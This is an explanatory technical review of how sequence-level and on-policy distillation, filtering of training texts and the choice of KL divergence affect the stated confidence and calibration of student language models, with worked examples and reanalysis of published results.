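The pump teacher is equally confident in every answer, so its replies contain no expressions of doubt for a developer to filter out. Most teachers are more confident in some answers than in others, and the usual methods of choosing training texts tend to discard the less confident ones.

The original form of sequence-level distillation trains the student on only the teacher's most probable output for each input. In *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, Kim and Rush measured how much of the total probability English-to-German translation models gave their own top translations. A student trained on human translations gave 0.9% on average, and one that also learned from the teacher's probabilities for each word gave 1.0%. A student trained on the teacher's single best translations gave 16.9%, although the teacher itself gave only 1.3%.

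This student translated much better than the one trained on human translations, scoring 18.9 against 14.7 on BLEU, a standard measure of overlap with human translations. But it was worse at predicting what human translators wrote. Its perplexity, which is lower when a model gives real text a higher probability, was 22.7, compared with 8.2 for the student trained on human translations and 8.0 for one trained word by word. Kim and Rush saw the concentrated probabilities as an advantage because the student no longer needed a slow search to find a good translation, but the concentration is a drawback for anyone using those probabilities to judge the student's confidence.

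Choosing only the teacher's most probable output could also remove hedged wording. Suppose an unsure teacher gives a plain "Yes" a probability of 0.3 and splits the other 0.7 equally among ten cautious replies such as "Probably" and "I think so". Seven in ten of its sampled replies would express doubt, but the student would train on "Yes" because it is the most probable single reply.

Developers now often sample several texts and keep those with a correct final answer. *Beyond Rejection Sampling* (2026) describes this procedure, rejection-sampling fine-tuning, and notes that discarding every wrong attempt also loses the full range of the teacher's reasoning. The filter also reduces the doubt the student sees. If a calibrated teacher gives 100 replies, half with a stated confidence of 90% and half with 50%, then 45 of the first group and 25 of the second are right. Keeping only those 70 raises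 the mean stated confidence from 70% to 76% and cuts the share of replies at 50% confidence from 50% to 36%. The student also never sees an example where the teacher was unsure and wrong. For the pump teacher, which is right 98% of the time, the filter would change almost nothing.

In *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, Li, Du and colleagues (2026) trained a student of this kind, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on mathematical solutions from a 32-billion-parameter teacher, keeping only those with correct answers. They measured confidence by how concentrated the model's next-token probabilities were. Before the student began to reason, its confidence barely predicted which problems it would solve, with an average AUROC of 0.53, compared with 0.59 for the original model. Confidence was more useful during reasoning, when stopping the least confident attempts early raised accuracy on the AIME 2024 competition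 from 18.8% to 26.9%. After the student had finished, confidence was a poor guide again. Choosing the most confident of many attempts gave an average accuracy of 47.2% over four tests, compared with 59.8% for a majority vote.

Li and colleagues suggest that finished attempts are hard to tell apart because all of them follow the teacher's style. They did not train a student on unfiltered solutions, so the experiment cannot show what the filter contributed. They also did not measure stated confidence.

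Filtering does not always harm calibration. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) reports a low average ECE of 0.034 after fine-tuning, even though on two of its tests the model trained on its own correct solutions. The paper attributes this to maximum-likelihood training, which matches the distribution of the data. That explanation covers the probabilities a model assigns, but a student can still learn to copy a written "98% sure" that was true only of the teacher. In those two tests, the model was also its own teacher and had no extra information when it wrote the solutions.

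Developers can keep the wrong attempts. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) uses a model's own attempts to set confidence targets, and trains the model's stated confidence without training it to imitate faulty reasoning.

### Tone and borrowed authority

Most replies contain no percentage, so any confidence they express is in the wording. A teacher that has seen the answer is more likely to write "clearly" or "this confirms", and the student learns these words like any others. Zhang and colleagues argue that this is how students inherit the assertive style of successful texts.

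Training can transfer tone from one model to another. In *Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), an image-describing model learned from pairs of replies that another language model had ranked. Afterwards it used "seems to be" about four times as often and "possibly" 1.2 times as often. This was preference training, not distillation, and it made the model more cautious, but training can probably transfer assertiveness in the same way.

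A student can also pick up its teacher's style without its accuracy. *Different Teachers, Different Capabilities* (2026) describes a 600-million-parameter student that learned to summarise news articles from a reasoning model. The student became specific like its teacher, but not as faithful to the source. When an article was short and had few specifics, the student tended to make them up.

Very few studies have measured expressions of confidence by students whose teachers had privileged information. The closest is *Hindsight-Guided Rationale Distillation for Rare Disease Diagnosis* (Singh, Pathak and Singh, 2026). The teacher, an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model, received a patient's case history and the correct diagnosis, and wrote reasoning that led to that diagnosis. A 1.5-billion-parameter student then trained on 18,388 of these texts, with only the case history as input.

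The teacher often revealed that it had seen the answer. In one text it wrote "I think the ground truth is Nemaline myopathy", a muscle disease. Such statements were always true in the training texts, and the student learned to write them too. On 2,000 new cases, it claimed to know the "ground truth" in 33.9% of its replies, although nobody had given it a diagnosis, and 89.1% of those claims named the wrong disease.

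The student then seemed to treat its own false claims as true. When its claimed "ground truth" was wrong, it still gave that disease as its final diagnosis 74.5% of the time. Its accuracy was 2.7% in these cases and 20.5% when it made no such claim. Part of the difference may be because these cases were harder, since a second student that never made such claims was also less accurate on them (10.6%) than on the others (21.9%).

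Singh and colleagues trained this second student on the same texts with the "ground truth" sentences deleted. It almost never wrote such sentences itself, and its overall accuracy was 19.6%, compared with 17.2% for the first student. But its replies also sounded more certain. Expressions of uncertainty fell from 4.5 to 2.1 per reply, and confident assertions rose from 0.31 to 0.51. They suggest that the first student hedged more because it often argued against the "ground truth" it had invented.

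Deleting the sentences did not remove the certainty that came from seeing the diagnosis. In the muscle disease example, the edited text still describes "classic signs of nemaline myopathy" and concludes that the symptoms fit well. The study had only one training run per student and no numerical confidence, so it cannot show how large the overconfidence gap was.

In *Thinking Out Loud*, Zeng, Xuan and colleagues (2025) measured the stated confidence of students that DeepSeek had trained on about 800,000 texts from its R1 model. This teacher was far larger than the students and stored many more facts, but it had no documents or solutions that they lacked. The table compares the 32-billion-parameter student with an ordinary instruction-tuned model of the same size and family.

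| Test | R1's accuracy | Ordinary model: accuracy | Ordinary model: ECE | Student: accuracy | Student: ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME (mathematics) | 68.0% | 9.7% | 0.752 | 65.7% | 0.240 |
| GPQA (science) | 68.7% | 39.4% | 0.411 | 62.6% | 0.217 |
| SimpleQA (facts) | 29.7% | 5.3% | 0.623 | 7.3% | 0.702 |
| FreshQA (recent facts) | 53.5% | 35.2% | 0.438 | 36.3% | 0.483 |

In mathematics and science, the student came close to its teacher's accuracy, and its stated confidence was much better calibrated than the ordinary model's. On factual questions, it was far less accurate than R1, and its calibration was worse. This pattern is expected if the student learned to sound as confident as its teacher, because that confidence is justified only where the student also learned to answer correctly.

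The students also hardly ever declined to answer. Across the two factual tests, the ordinary model declined 2,492 times and the student 76 times, close to R1's 81. When the student answered questions that the ordinary model had declined, it was right 3.7% of the time.

But copying is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the student appears to have been more confident than its teacher, R1. The student's stated confidence on SimpleQA averaged about 77% and R1's about 62%, assuming nearly all of the calibration error was overconfidence. The comparison with the ordinary model is also imperfect, because the student started from a base model without instruction tuning, and the ordinary model may have learned to decline questions during that tuning.

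## Does it help to train on the student's own answers?

In on-policy distillation, the teacher scores text that the student has written, so its scores can reflect the student's mistakes. If the student writes "yes" about a pump whose warranty has run out, the predictions of a teacher with the sales database can differ from the student's from the next token on. This is close to the counterfactual teaching that Ortega and colleagues propose, so it might prevent the false certainty that students copy from fixed texts. Whether it does depends on what the teacher's prompt contains and on which KL divergence the training minimises.

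### SDFT and SDPO

*Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) introduced self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT), which needs an expert's demonstration for each question. The teacher is a copy of the student, and its weights slowly follow the student's during training. The student sees only the question, while the teacher's prompt also contains the demonstration and an instruction to answer in its own way. On a test of tool use, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved 42% of the tasks without demonstrations and 100% with them.

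Self-distillation policy optimization (SDPO), from *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026), does not use demonstrations. The student attempts each problem several times, and an automatic checker marks the attempts. The teacher's prompt then contains a successful attempt or, if there is none, feedback such as an error message. In one example, the student has to write a Python function that returns all numbers from 1 to n, and the feedback is "Don't include n." Given this feedback, the teacher lowers the probability of the few tokens in the student's code that cause the error and leaves the rest almost unchanged. On science questions and tool use, SDPO reached 70.2% accuracy, compared with 66.6% for GRPO, a standard reinforcement learning method.

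Both methods start from the same loss, the reverse KL at each token of the student's text:

E[ Σᵢ Σᵥ s(v | x, y<i) log( s(v | x, y<i) / t(v | x, z, y<i) ) ]

Here y is a text sampled from the student, i is a position in it, y<i is the text before i, and v runs over the vocabulary. As before, s is the student, t the teacher, x the question and z the privileged information. Zhang and colleagues point out that the sum includes every position. If replies end with a statement such as "Confidence: 0.85", the teacher supplies targets for those digits too.

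### What the teacher does with the student's stated confidence

Suppose the pump student has written "Yes, it is under warranty. I am", and the teacher now gives its probabilities for the confidence figure that comes next. If the teacher checks the student's answer against the database, it will favour "98%" for six pumps in ten and "2%" for the other four. The targets cover all pumps because the student wrote "yes" without knowing the date of sale. In a fixed set of texts, by contrast, "yes" occurs only where the teacher was sure of it.

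A student that learns these targets will state an average confidence of 59.6% after a "yes", which is how often that answer is right. It would still state "98%" or "2%" in single replies, but it would no longer have the overconfidence gap that came from copying whole replies.

Training on the student's own answers only works if the teacher judges those answers, and the prompts in use do little to encourage this. The SDFT prompt that Zhang and colleagues print contains a demonstration ending in "Confidence: 1.0". With this in its prompt, the teacher will probably favour 1.0 whatever the student has answered. In SDPO, the template of Hübotter and colleagues gives a successful attempt back to the teacher as the correct solution. The teacher then scores a text that is already in its prompt, so it will tend to favour whatever confidence that text states. For a failed attempt, the prompt contains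 a different attempt that succeeded, along with its stated confidence. The stated confidences in the teacher's prompt therefore all come from successful attempts. If the teacher favours 1.0 every time, the student will learn to state 1.0 under any divergence.

There is some evidence that students pick up wording from the teacher's prompt even when they train on their own text. Shenfeld and colleagues found that SDFT students sometimes began with phrases like "Based on the text..." when they had been given no text. Leaving the first few tokens out of the loss mostly stopped this. But confidence statements usually come at the end of a reply, so this fix would miss them.

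### Reverse KL and the geometric mean

The student's token probabilities raise a separate problem. When it writes yes or no, it still has to give the same probability to every question in a group that looks alike. Under forward KL, the best choice was the ordinary average of the teacher's probabilities, 0.596 for A. Under reverse KL the best choice is different. For a single question, the loss is

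Σ s(y | x) ( log s(y | x) − E[log t(y | x, Z) | x] )

so the teacher now enters through the average of its log-probabilities. Let g(y) be exp(E[log t(y | x, Z) | x]), the geometric mean of the probabilities that the teacher gives to answer y, and let C be the sum of g(y) over all answers. The loss can then be rewritten as

KL(s ‖ g/C) − log C

The student cannot change C, and a KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero when its two distributions are equal. The best student therefore gives each answer y the probability g(y)/C.

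In the pump example, g(A) is 0.98^0.6 × 0.02^0.4, or 0.207, and g(B) is 0.02^0.6 × 0.98^0.4, or 0.095. After rescaling, the student gives A a probability of 0.685, although only 59.6% of the pumps are under warranty. The student is overconfident by 9 points even though its teacher is calibrated and it has unlimited data.

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville, 2026) derives the same optimum in a more general form, which includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The penalty can limit the error in the student's confidence. If the pump student started at the correct 0.596 and the penalty had the same weight as the distillation loss, the student would end at 0.642.

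With two answers, the geometric mean amounts to averaging log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)). If the teacher favours A on a fraction f of the questions and is always c sure of the answer it favours, the student's log-odds for A are

(2f − 1) log(c/(1 − c))

As c approaches 1, the true share of A's approaches f, but these log-odds grow without limit, so the student becomes more overconfident as the teacher becomes more confident. The table also includes the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a compromise that compares each model's distribution with the average of the two. In every row, the teacher is calibrated and favours A on 60% of the questions.

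| Teacher's confidence in its favoured answer | Pumps under warranty | Student's confidence in A: forward KL | Jensen–Shannon | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 56% | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| 98% | 60% | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| 99.9% | 60% | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.80 |

Privileged information often makes a teacher nearly certain, which is where reverse KL does worst.

Reverse KL can even lead the student to the wrong answer. Suppose four pumps in ten have an old date of sale that almost rules out a claim, so the teacher gives A a probability of 0.001. The other six have a recent date that leaves some doubt, so the teacher gives A a probability of 0.9. Then 54% of the pumps are under warranty, but the student gives A a probability of 0.19. It answers "no" with 81% confidence and is right 46% of the time. A single probability close to zero greatly lowers a geometric mean, so the student avoids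 any answer that the teacher sometimes rules out.

### Does privileged information make entropy collapse?

If the teacher favours A on exactly half of the questions, its log-odds cancel and the student gives A a probability of 0.5, which is correct. This holds however sure the teacher is, so reverse KL doesn't always sharpen the student's probabilities.

That is a problem for Proposition 2 of Zhang and colleagues, which links privileged information to what they call entropy collapse. Entropy, −Σ p log p, measures how widely a distribution is spread. It is zero when one answer is certain and 0.693 when the probability is split evenly between two. The first part of the proposition is a standard result in information theory: if the privileged information reveals anything about the reply, the teacher's distribution has lower entropy on average than the distribution given the question alone. In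 the pump example, the entropy is 0.098 with the privileged information and 0.675 without it.

The proposition then claims that minimising reverse KL also makes the student artificially sharp. The proof is only a verbal argument that reverse KL heavily penalises the student for using tokens to which the teacher gives low probability, so the student must concentrate on the same few tokens as the teacher. But the teacher favours different tokens depending on the privileged information, which the student doesn't have. With an even split, the teacher's entropy is 0.098 and the entropy given the question is 0.693, so the proposition's premise holds, yet the student's entropy stays at 0.693. With the 60/40 split, the distortion is real but small, with the student's entropy falling from 0.675 to 0.623.

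The claim is more plausible for tokens that the teacher favours regardless of the details, such as "clearly" or a confidence of 1.0. The student can match the teacher exactly on these tokens, and it becomes just as certain.

Repeated self-distillation can also turn mild sharpening into collapse. Suppose a problem has two correct solutions and the student chooses the first 70% of the time. A teacher shown one of these solutions gives that solution a probability of 0.98. If training under reverse KL runs to convergence, the student will choose the first solution 83% of the time. In SDPO, the student's correct answers then become the next teacher's examples, so two more rounds raise this to 93% and then 97%.

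Nicolicioiu and colleagues found signs of such a loop in Qwen3-1.7B, which they trained to find paths through graphs with several valid routes. The self-distilled model did well on its first attempt, but further attempts solved few additional problems. It also solved none of a harder set that required less common routes. Models trained with GRPO gained much more from extra attempts. Reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward gives two correct solutions the same reward, so its optimum keeps their original ratio.

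Shenfeld and colleagues report a result that seems to conflict with this. Their SDFT students kept their advantage when allowed up to 128 attempts per problem, which the researchers take as evidence against entropy collapse. The two findings may still be compatible. SDFT's demonstrations come from experts, so they do not follow the student's own habits, and the researchers compared SDFT with the original model and ordinary fine-tuning, not with reinforcement learning.

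### Forward KL raises entropy above the teacher's

Zucchet and Linderman (2026), in *Divergence Controls Entropy in Distillation*, give the most thorough account of how the choice of divergence affects a student. For forward KL they prove an identity:

student's entropy = teacher's entropy + forward KL from teacher to student

A student that can't match its teacher becomes less certain than the teacher. Its entropy is higher than the teacher's by exactly the divergence that remains between them, when all three quantities are averaged over the positions in the training texts. For example, the pump student that learned a probability of 0.596 has an entropy of 0.675, which is the teacher's 0.098 plus a divergence of 0.577.

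The proof relies on the fact that, once training has converged, multiplying all of the student's logits (its raw scores before they become probabilities) by a number slightly above 1 does not change the loss to first order. Averaged over all positions, the student's logits therefore have the same mean whether they are weighted by the student's probabilities or the teacher's. The student's entropy minus the teacher's equals the forward KL minus the gap between those two means. Because that gap averages zero, the student's entropy exceeds the teacher's by the forward KL on average.

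Training on ordinary text is a special case in which the teacher is the unknown source of the text. The identity then implies that a model's entropy equals its training loss. Zucchet and Linderman checked this on OLMo 2 and Pythia models with 70 million to 32 billion parameters, and the equality held closely at the end of pretraining. For OLMo 2, it also held on the fine-tuning data after fine-tuning.

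The identity describes only the training data, so it does not guarantee calibration on new questions. A student that memorises every old pump record satisfies the identity with a remaining divergence of zero, but is badly overconfident about new customers' pumps.

They find no such rule for reverse KL. They trained a small linear student to reproduce a separate target distribution for each of up to 67,584 contexts. Reverse KL usually gave the student less entropy than its teacher. But when there were too many contexts to fit, or the teacher's distributions were very spread out, the student's entropy rose above the teacher's. This happens because reverse KL contains a term that rewards the student's entropy, and this term dominates when the teacher's distribution is nearly uniform. In their language model experiments, the student's average entropy never rose above the teacher's.

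The pump student trained with reverse KL is overconfident, with an entropy of 0.623 where the question alone justifies 0.675. Its entropy is still far above the teacher's 0.098, because the student cannot reproduce judgements that depend on a hidden date. Comparing the student with the teacher would therefore wrongly suggest that the student is cautious.

Zucchet and Linderman also show that when the student is already close to the teacher in every context, the two divergences have nearly the same gradient, so the choice between them hardly matters. When the teacher has privileged information, the student usually can't get that close, so the choice matters even for a large student with plenty of data.

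### The student's own text or reverse KL?

On-policy training usually uses reverse KL, so their effects are easy to confuse. Zucchet and Linderman separated them by training Qwen3-0.6B-Base on mathematics problems in four ways, combining either the student's or the teacher's text with either forward or reverse KL. They repeated this with three teachers of different sizes, for twelve runs in total.

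Forward KL raised the student's entropy and reverse KL lowered it, for every teacher and both kinds of text. Training on the student's own text gave slightly higher entropy than training on the teacher's, but the choice of divergence had two to three times as large an effect. The low entropy of on-policy distillation therefore seems to come from reverse KL. Each combination had only one run, and the teachers had no privileged information. The experiment also measured entropy over whole solutions, so it doesn't show which students were overconfident about their answers.

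Their self-distillation experiments are closer to the case of a better-informed teacher. They trained Olmo-3-7B-Instruct on chemistry questions with SDPO and gave the teacher a successful attempt from the same batch. They varied the divergence, how quickly the teacher's weights followed the student's, and how many tokens the loss covered.

With reverse KL, entropy collapsed. The teacher's extra information narrows its distribution, reverse KL narrows the student's further, and the student's weights are then used to update the teacher. Under the Jensen–Shannon divergence, entropy also collapsed when the teacher was always the current student, but it stayed stable when the teacher's weights followed the student's slowly or stayed fixed.

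The frozen teacher is the most informative case because it was also given successful attempts, yet the collapse did not occur. Privileged information alone is therefore not enough to cause the collapse. A feedback loop between student and teacher, or a divergence that narrows the distribution further, also seems to be necessary.

A third way to keep entropy up was to compute the loss on fewer of the student's most probable tokens and group the rest into one extra category. As long as entropy did not collapse, these choices changed accuracy by only a few percentage points.

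The results were similar when Qwen3-0.6B trained on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with three runs per setting. Reverse KL left the model less accurate than before training at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, while settings closer to forward KL still improved its accuracy at a learning rate three times as high. In longer runs of 500 steps, with one run per setting, only pure forward KL left the model with more entropy than it had before training, and a mixture a quarter of the way from forward to reverse KL left it with less.

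Zucchet and Linderman conclude that the best settings make up for the entropy lost to privileged information. That is good advice for keeping training stable, but they did not measure calibration. They also never varied the privileged information, for example by giving the teacher an irrelevant attempt, so their experiments do not show how much of the entropy loss it caused.

Many developers have moved away from reverse KL. Shenfeld and colleagues derive SDFT from reverse KL but report that forward KL worked best in practice, and Zucchet and Linderman note that the released code uses forward KL. Hübotter and colleagues adopted the Jensen–Shannon divergence for stability. *On-Policy Self-Distillation Does Not Require Verified Privileged Information* (2026) uses forward KL on the student's own text and gives the teacher correct or incorrect reasoning as extra context.

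*Self-Supervised On-Policy Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026) also uses forward KL, but caps each token's contribution to the loss at 0.05. This cap undoes the averaging, because a term above it has no gradient and so doesn't move the student towards the teacher's preferred answer. For a pump student at 0.596, the term for A is about 0.49 when the teacher favours A, which is above the cap.

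Zhang and colleagues list reverse KL among the settings for their SDPO runs, so the overconfidence they measured may differ from what SDPO produces with the settings its developers recommend.

### Low entropy and overconfidence

Entropy depends only on a model's probabilities, while overconfidence also depends on how often the model is right. The pump teacher has very low entropy and is perfectly calibrated. The student that settled on one of two correct solutions has also lost entropy, but its confidence is justified because it still gets the right answer.

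Token entropy is an even less direct guide, because a model can word one answer in many ways or reach several answers in a similar style. Nicolicioiu and colleagues found that it did not capture the loss of different solution strategies. It also doesn't measure stated confidence, since a student can write varied reasoning and still end every reply with "Confidence: 1.0". To find out whether a divergence causes overconfidence, one has to compare confidence with accuracy.

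Cao, Jin and colleagues (2026) do so in *Bernoulli On-Policy Distillation*. They start from a cheap version of reverse KL that looks only at the token the student actually wrote. Its gradient for that token's score has size

|log t − log s| × (1 − s)

where t and s are the teacher's and student's probabilities for the token. The factor 1 − s makes the correction very small when the student is confident. If the student gives a token 0.95 and the teacher gives it 0.60, the gradient is only 0.023. In their main experiment, about 72% of the tokens had a student probability above 0.9, but these tokens received only 2.4% of the total gradient.

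The alternative loss treats each token as a yes-or-no question (is this the next token?) and trains the student to match the teacher's probability of "yes". The gradient becomes s − t, which is 0.35 in the same example. The confident tokens then received 46.5% of the total gradient. When Qwen3-4B taught Qwen3-1.7B mathematics, average accuracy on five tests was 51.8% with this loss, compared with 44.4% with the usual one. The student's confidence also fell from above 0.9 to below it on more tokens, so the stronger corrections made the student less confident at the token level.

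Cao and colleagues measured calibration by answer frequency, sampling eight answers to each problem in MATH500, a set of competition problems. The student trained with the new loss had a lower ECE and higher accuracy than the one trained with the usual loss. This is direct evidence that the loss used in on-policy distillation can affect the calibration of answer frequency, although the higher accuracy may account for part of the lower ECE.

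With only two possible answers, the new loss differs from forward KL only by an amount the student can't change. In the pump example, it would therefore bring the student back to 0.596. Cao and colleagues used stronger models with no privileged information as teachers, so their experiments don't test this prediction.

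## How overconfident are such students when measured?

The most direct measurements come from *The Illusion of Certainty*, in which Zhang and colleagues recorded two models' stated confidence before and after self-distillation from a better-informed teacher. On the task they had trained for, both models became more confident, but their accuracy rose more, so the overconfidence gap narrowed. On a task they had not trained for, the gap stayed about the same or widened, in one case by 8 points.

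### Before and after training

The researchers trained and tested Qwen3-8B and Olmo-3-7B-Instruct on two tasks. One was answering chemistry questions with four options, such as which molecule is needed to make a given product. The other was tool use, where the model read the documentation of some software tools and had to write the call that would meet a user's request. Every prompt asked for a confidence figure between 0 and 1 at the end of the reply. Each model was trained on each task with SDFT, where the teacher sees an expert's demonstration, and with SDPO, where the teacher sees a successful attempt.

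| Test and model | Training | Accuracy | Mean stated confidence | Gap (points) | Strict pairwise ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry, Qwen3-8B | None | 31.0% | 0.897 | 58.7 | 0.307 |
| | SDFT | 49.1% | 0.972 | 48.1 | 0.387 |
| | SDPO | 80.6% | 0.935 | 12.9 | 0.571 |
| Chemistry, Olmo-3-7B | None | 33.8% | 0.831 | 49.3 | 0.488 |
| | SDFT | 45.2% | 0.882 | 43.0 | 0.397 |
| | SDPO | 63.0% | 0.949 | 31.9 | 0.505 |
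| Tool use, Qwen3-8B | None | 64.7% | 0.971 | 32.4 | 0.396 |
| | SDFT | 67.6% | 0.996 | 32.0 | 0.085 |
| | SDPO | 66.2% | 0.973 | 31.1 | 0.504 |
| Tool use, Olmo-3-7B | None | 54.4% | 0.911 | 36.7 | 0.351 |
| | SDFT | 67.6% | 0.981 | 30.5 | 0.503 |
| | SDPO | 68.0% | 0.985 | 30.5 | 0.494 |

In all eight of Zhang and colleagues' comparisons with the original model, distillation raised confidence but narrowed the gap between confidence and accuracy. They nevertheless write that distillation systematically worsens overconfidence and widens the gap. For Qwen3-8B on chemistry, SDFT raised mean confidence by 7.5 points and accuracy by 18.1, so the gap fell from 58.7 to 48.1 points. ECE and the Brier score also improved in every comparison.

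The original models were already very overconfident. Qwen3-8B did little better on chemistry than the 25% it would have got by guessing, yet its stated confidence averaged 0.897. On tool use its confidence started at 0.971 and could rise by only 2.9 points, so almost any gain in accuracy would have narrowed the gap between confidence and accuracy. These models had also already been through some distillation, since Qwen3 is on Lambert's list of models trained with it.

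Some of the changes are too small to mean anything. The SDFT accuracies are consistent with test sets of about 210 chemistry questions and 68 tool-use questions, so one tool-use question would be worth 1.5 points. Qwen3-8B's gap on tool use moved by only 0.4 points under SDFT and 1.3 under SDPO, and the paper gives no error bars. Chemistry accuracy rose by 11 to 50 points, which is much too large to be chance.

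The SDPO figures are also inconsistent. ECE can't be smaller than the overconfidence gap for the same set of answers, yet the paper reports an ECE of 0.286 and a gap of 0.319 for Olmo's SDPO student on chemistry, and 0.298 and 0.311 for Qwen3-8B's on tool use. The two measures must come from different answers or different calculations. The discrepancy is at most about 3 points, so it doesn't affect the large improvement in chemistry, but it is bigger than the change in Qwen3-8B's gap on tool use.

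The gap on tool use may also be overstated, because the checker marks a call wrong unless it matches a reference answer, and some of the calls it rejects look reasonable. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks for a Bible verse, and the SDFT student adds the optional settings "King James Version" and "English" to an otherwise correct call. The student states a confidence of 1.0, but the call is marked wrong because the reference answer has no optional settings. In another example, the student is marked wrong for looking up a holiday's identifier before requesting the details, where the reference answer uses a guessed identifier. The student is asked how likely its action is to succeed, and both actions might well have worked. If such cases are common, the students are less overconfident on tool use than the table indicates.

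### Fewer mistakes, but more confidence in them

A student can have a narrower gap without being less confident when it is wrong. The paper doesn't report confidence in wrong answers separately, but one can calculate limits on it from the other results.

Qwen3-8B's mean confidence in its wrong chemistry answers rose from at most 0.90 before SDFT to at least 0.945 after it. The first bound comes from the original model's Brier score of 0.559 and error rate of 0.69. The Brier score is at least the error rate multiplied by the mean squared confidence in wrong answers, so that mean square was at most 0.559/0.69 = 0.81, and mean confidence in wrong answers was at most its square root, 0.90. The second bound comes from the mean confidence over all answers after SDFT, which was 0.972. Even if every right answer had a confidence of 1.0, the wrong ones must have averaged at least 0.945 to produce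 that mean.

The SDFT student made fewer mistakes than the original model but was more confident in the ones it made. The same calculation shows that confidence in mistakes also rose for both SDFT students on tool use, but it is inconclusive for Olmo on chemistry. This is the best argument that distillation made these models more overconfident, and it matters to anyone who has to catch the remaining errors.

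Discrimination, measured by strict pairwise ranking with no credit for ties, improved in six of the eight comparisons and fell in the other two, both under SDFT. The larger fall was for Qwen3-8B on tool use, from 0.396 to 0.085. A student would score 0.085 if it stated a confidence of 1.0 for 63 of 68 answers and 0.95 for the other five, and two of those five were among its 22 mistakes. A user who checked only the answers below 1.0 would then catch two mistakes and miss 20.

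SDPO improved the ranking in all four cases, but even its students gave poor probability estimates. Qwen3-8B's SDPO student had the best Brier score on chemistry, 0.177, but would have improved this to 0.156 by stating its overall accuracy, 0.806, as its confidence in every answer. Every other model in the table, trained or not, would also have scored better by always stating its own accuracy.

### Confidence on a task the student did not train for

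Zhang and colleagues also tested each SDFT student on the other task. The gap was at least as large as the original model's in all four cases.

| Trained on | Tested on | Model | Accuracy before and after | Mean confidence before and after | Gap before and after (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use | Chemistry | Qwen3-8B | 31.0%, 36.7% | 0.897, 0.961 | 58.7, 59.4 |
| Tool use | Chemistry | Olmo-3-7B | 33.8%, 32.9% | 0.831, 0.903 | 49.3, 57.4 |
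| Chemistry | Tool use | Qwen3-8B | 64.7%, 66.2% | 0.971, 0.991 | 32.4, 32.9 |
| Chemistry | Tool use | Olmo-3-7B | 54.4%, 50.0% | 0.911, 0.872 | 36.7, 37.2 |

The only clear change is in Olmo's result on chemistry. Training on tool use made Olmo much better at tool use but no better at chemistry. It answered about two fewer chemistry questions correctly after the training, yet its confidence on chemistry rose by 7.2 points.

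This is plausible because both prompts end with nearly the same instruction to write "Confidence:" and a number, and a student that has learned to write a high number there can do so after any question. Learning to choose the right software call teaches a model very little about chemical reactions. Higher accuracy at least partly justifies the higher number on the task the student trained for.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that students memorise the distribution of confidence in their training domain and apply it elsewhere. Olmo's results in the other direction offer some support. After Olmo was trained on chemistry, its confidence averaged 0.882 on chemistry and fell from 0.911 to 0.872 on tool use, close to its chemistry level. Its accuracy on tool use fell too, so the gap between confidence and accuracy hardly changed. Qwen3-8B fits the explanation less well, because its confidence on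 tool use rose to 0.991, higher than its confidence on chemistry.

Training Qwen3-8B on tool use left its calibration on chemistry about as bad as before, with an ECE of 0.599 compared with the original model's 0.587. The paper describes the transfer results as a complete collapse of calibration, citing the 0.599, which is much worse than the 0.486 of the student trained on chemistry.

### A second round of training

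Developers often train a model on one task after another, and SDFT was designed to help it learn each new task without losing old skills. Zhang and colleagues took the students that had trained on one task, then trained and tested them on the other.

Discrimination was worse than after a single round in all four cases. On chemistry, strict pairwise ranking was 0.230 for Qwen3-8B, compared with 0.387 when it trained on chemistry alone, and 0.262 for Olmo, compared with 0.397. On tool use, Olmo scored 0.349 instead of 0.503. Qwen3-8B scored zero, meaning it never gave a right answer more confidence than a wrong one. Its mean confidence was 0.999, so it must have stated 1.0 almost every time.

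The effect on the gap was less consistent. Compared with the original models, the gap narrowed by 7 to 8 points for Qwen3-8B on chemistry and Olmo on tool use. It widened from 49.3 to 49.7 points for Olmo on chemistry, even though accuracy had risen by 9 points, and from 32.4 to 35.2 points for Qwen3-8B on tool use. That Qwen3-8B student had now trained on both tasks and got 64.7% of the tool-use questions right, the same as before any training.

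Zhang and colleagues call this "calibration forgetting". The name fits the loss of discrimination better than it does the gap, since neither the original models nor the students from the first round were calibrated. A second round on the same task would show whether the cause is the change of task or more training, but the paper doesn't include one.

### Larger models

Larger students did not seem less confident than smaller ones. Zhang and colleagues trained six Qwen3 models, from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, with SDFT. Mean confidence was close to 1.0 at every size, even though the smallest student failed nearly half the time.

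They present this as part of a "Scaling Law of Miscalibration". But if confidence is always 1.0, the overconfidence gap equals the error rate, so it shrinks as larger models make fewer mistakes. It should shrink faster under SDFT than under ordinary fine-tuning, because large models make better use of the demonstration in the teacher's prompt. On science questions, Shenfeld and colleagues found that SDFT did worse than ordinary fine-tuning with a 3-billion-parameter model, but beat it by 4 points with 7 billion parameters and by 7 points with 14 billion. Larger models still didn't learn to state a confidence that varies with their chance of being right. The comparison across sizes also can't show how much of the confidence came from distillation, because it compares SDFT with the researchers' own corrective method rather than with the original models.

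The other evidence for the scaling law is a test of twelve leading models on the chemistry questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro stated an average confidence of 99.7% and got 71.9% right, and DeepSeek-V3.1 stated 100.0% and got 56.7% right. But Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 83.8% confidence and got 83.8% right, and GPT-5.2 was slightly underconfident, averaging 60.8% confidence and getting 63.3% right. The paper links the other models' near-100% confidence to on-policy distillation and related training. The test can't establish that link, because the models differ in many other ways and their developers disclose little about the training.

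### Follow-up and related measurements

No independent group appears to have replicated these results by early December 2026. However, *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) already cites *The Illusion of Certainty* as evidence that calibration and capability can diverge.

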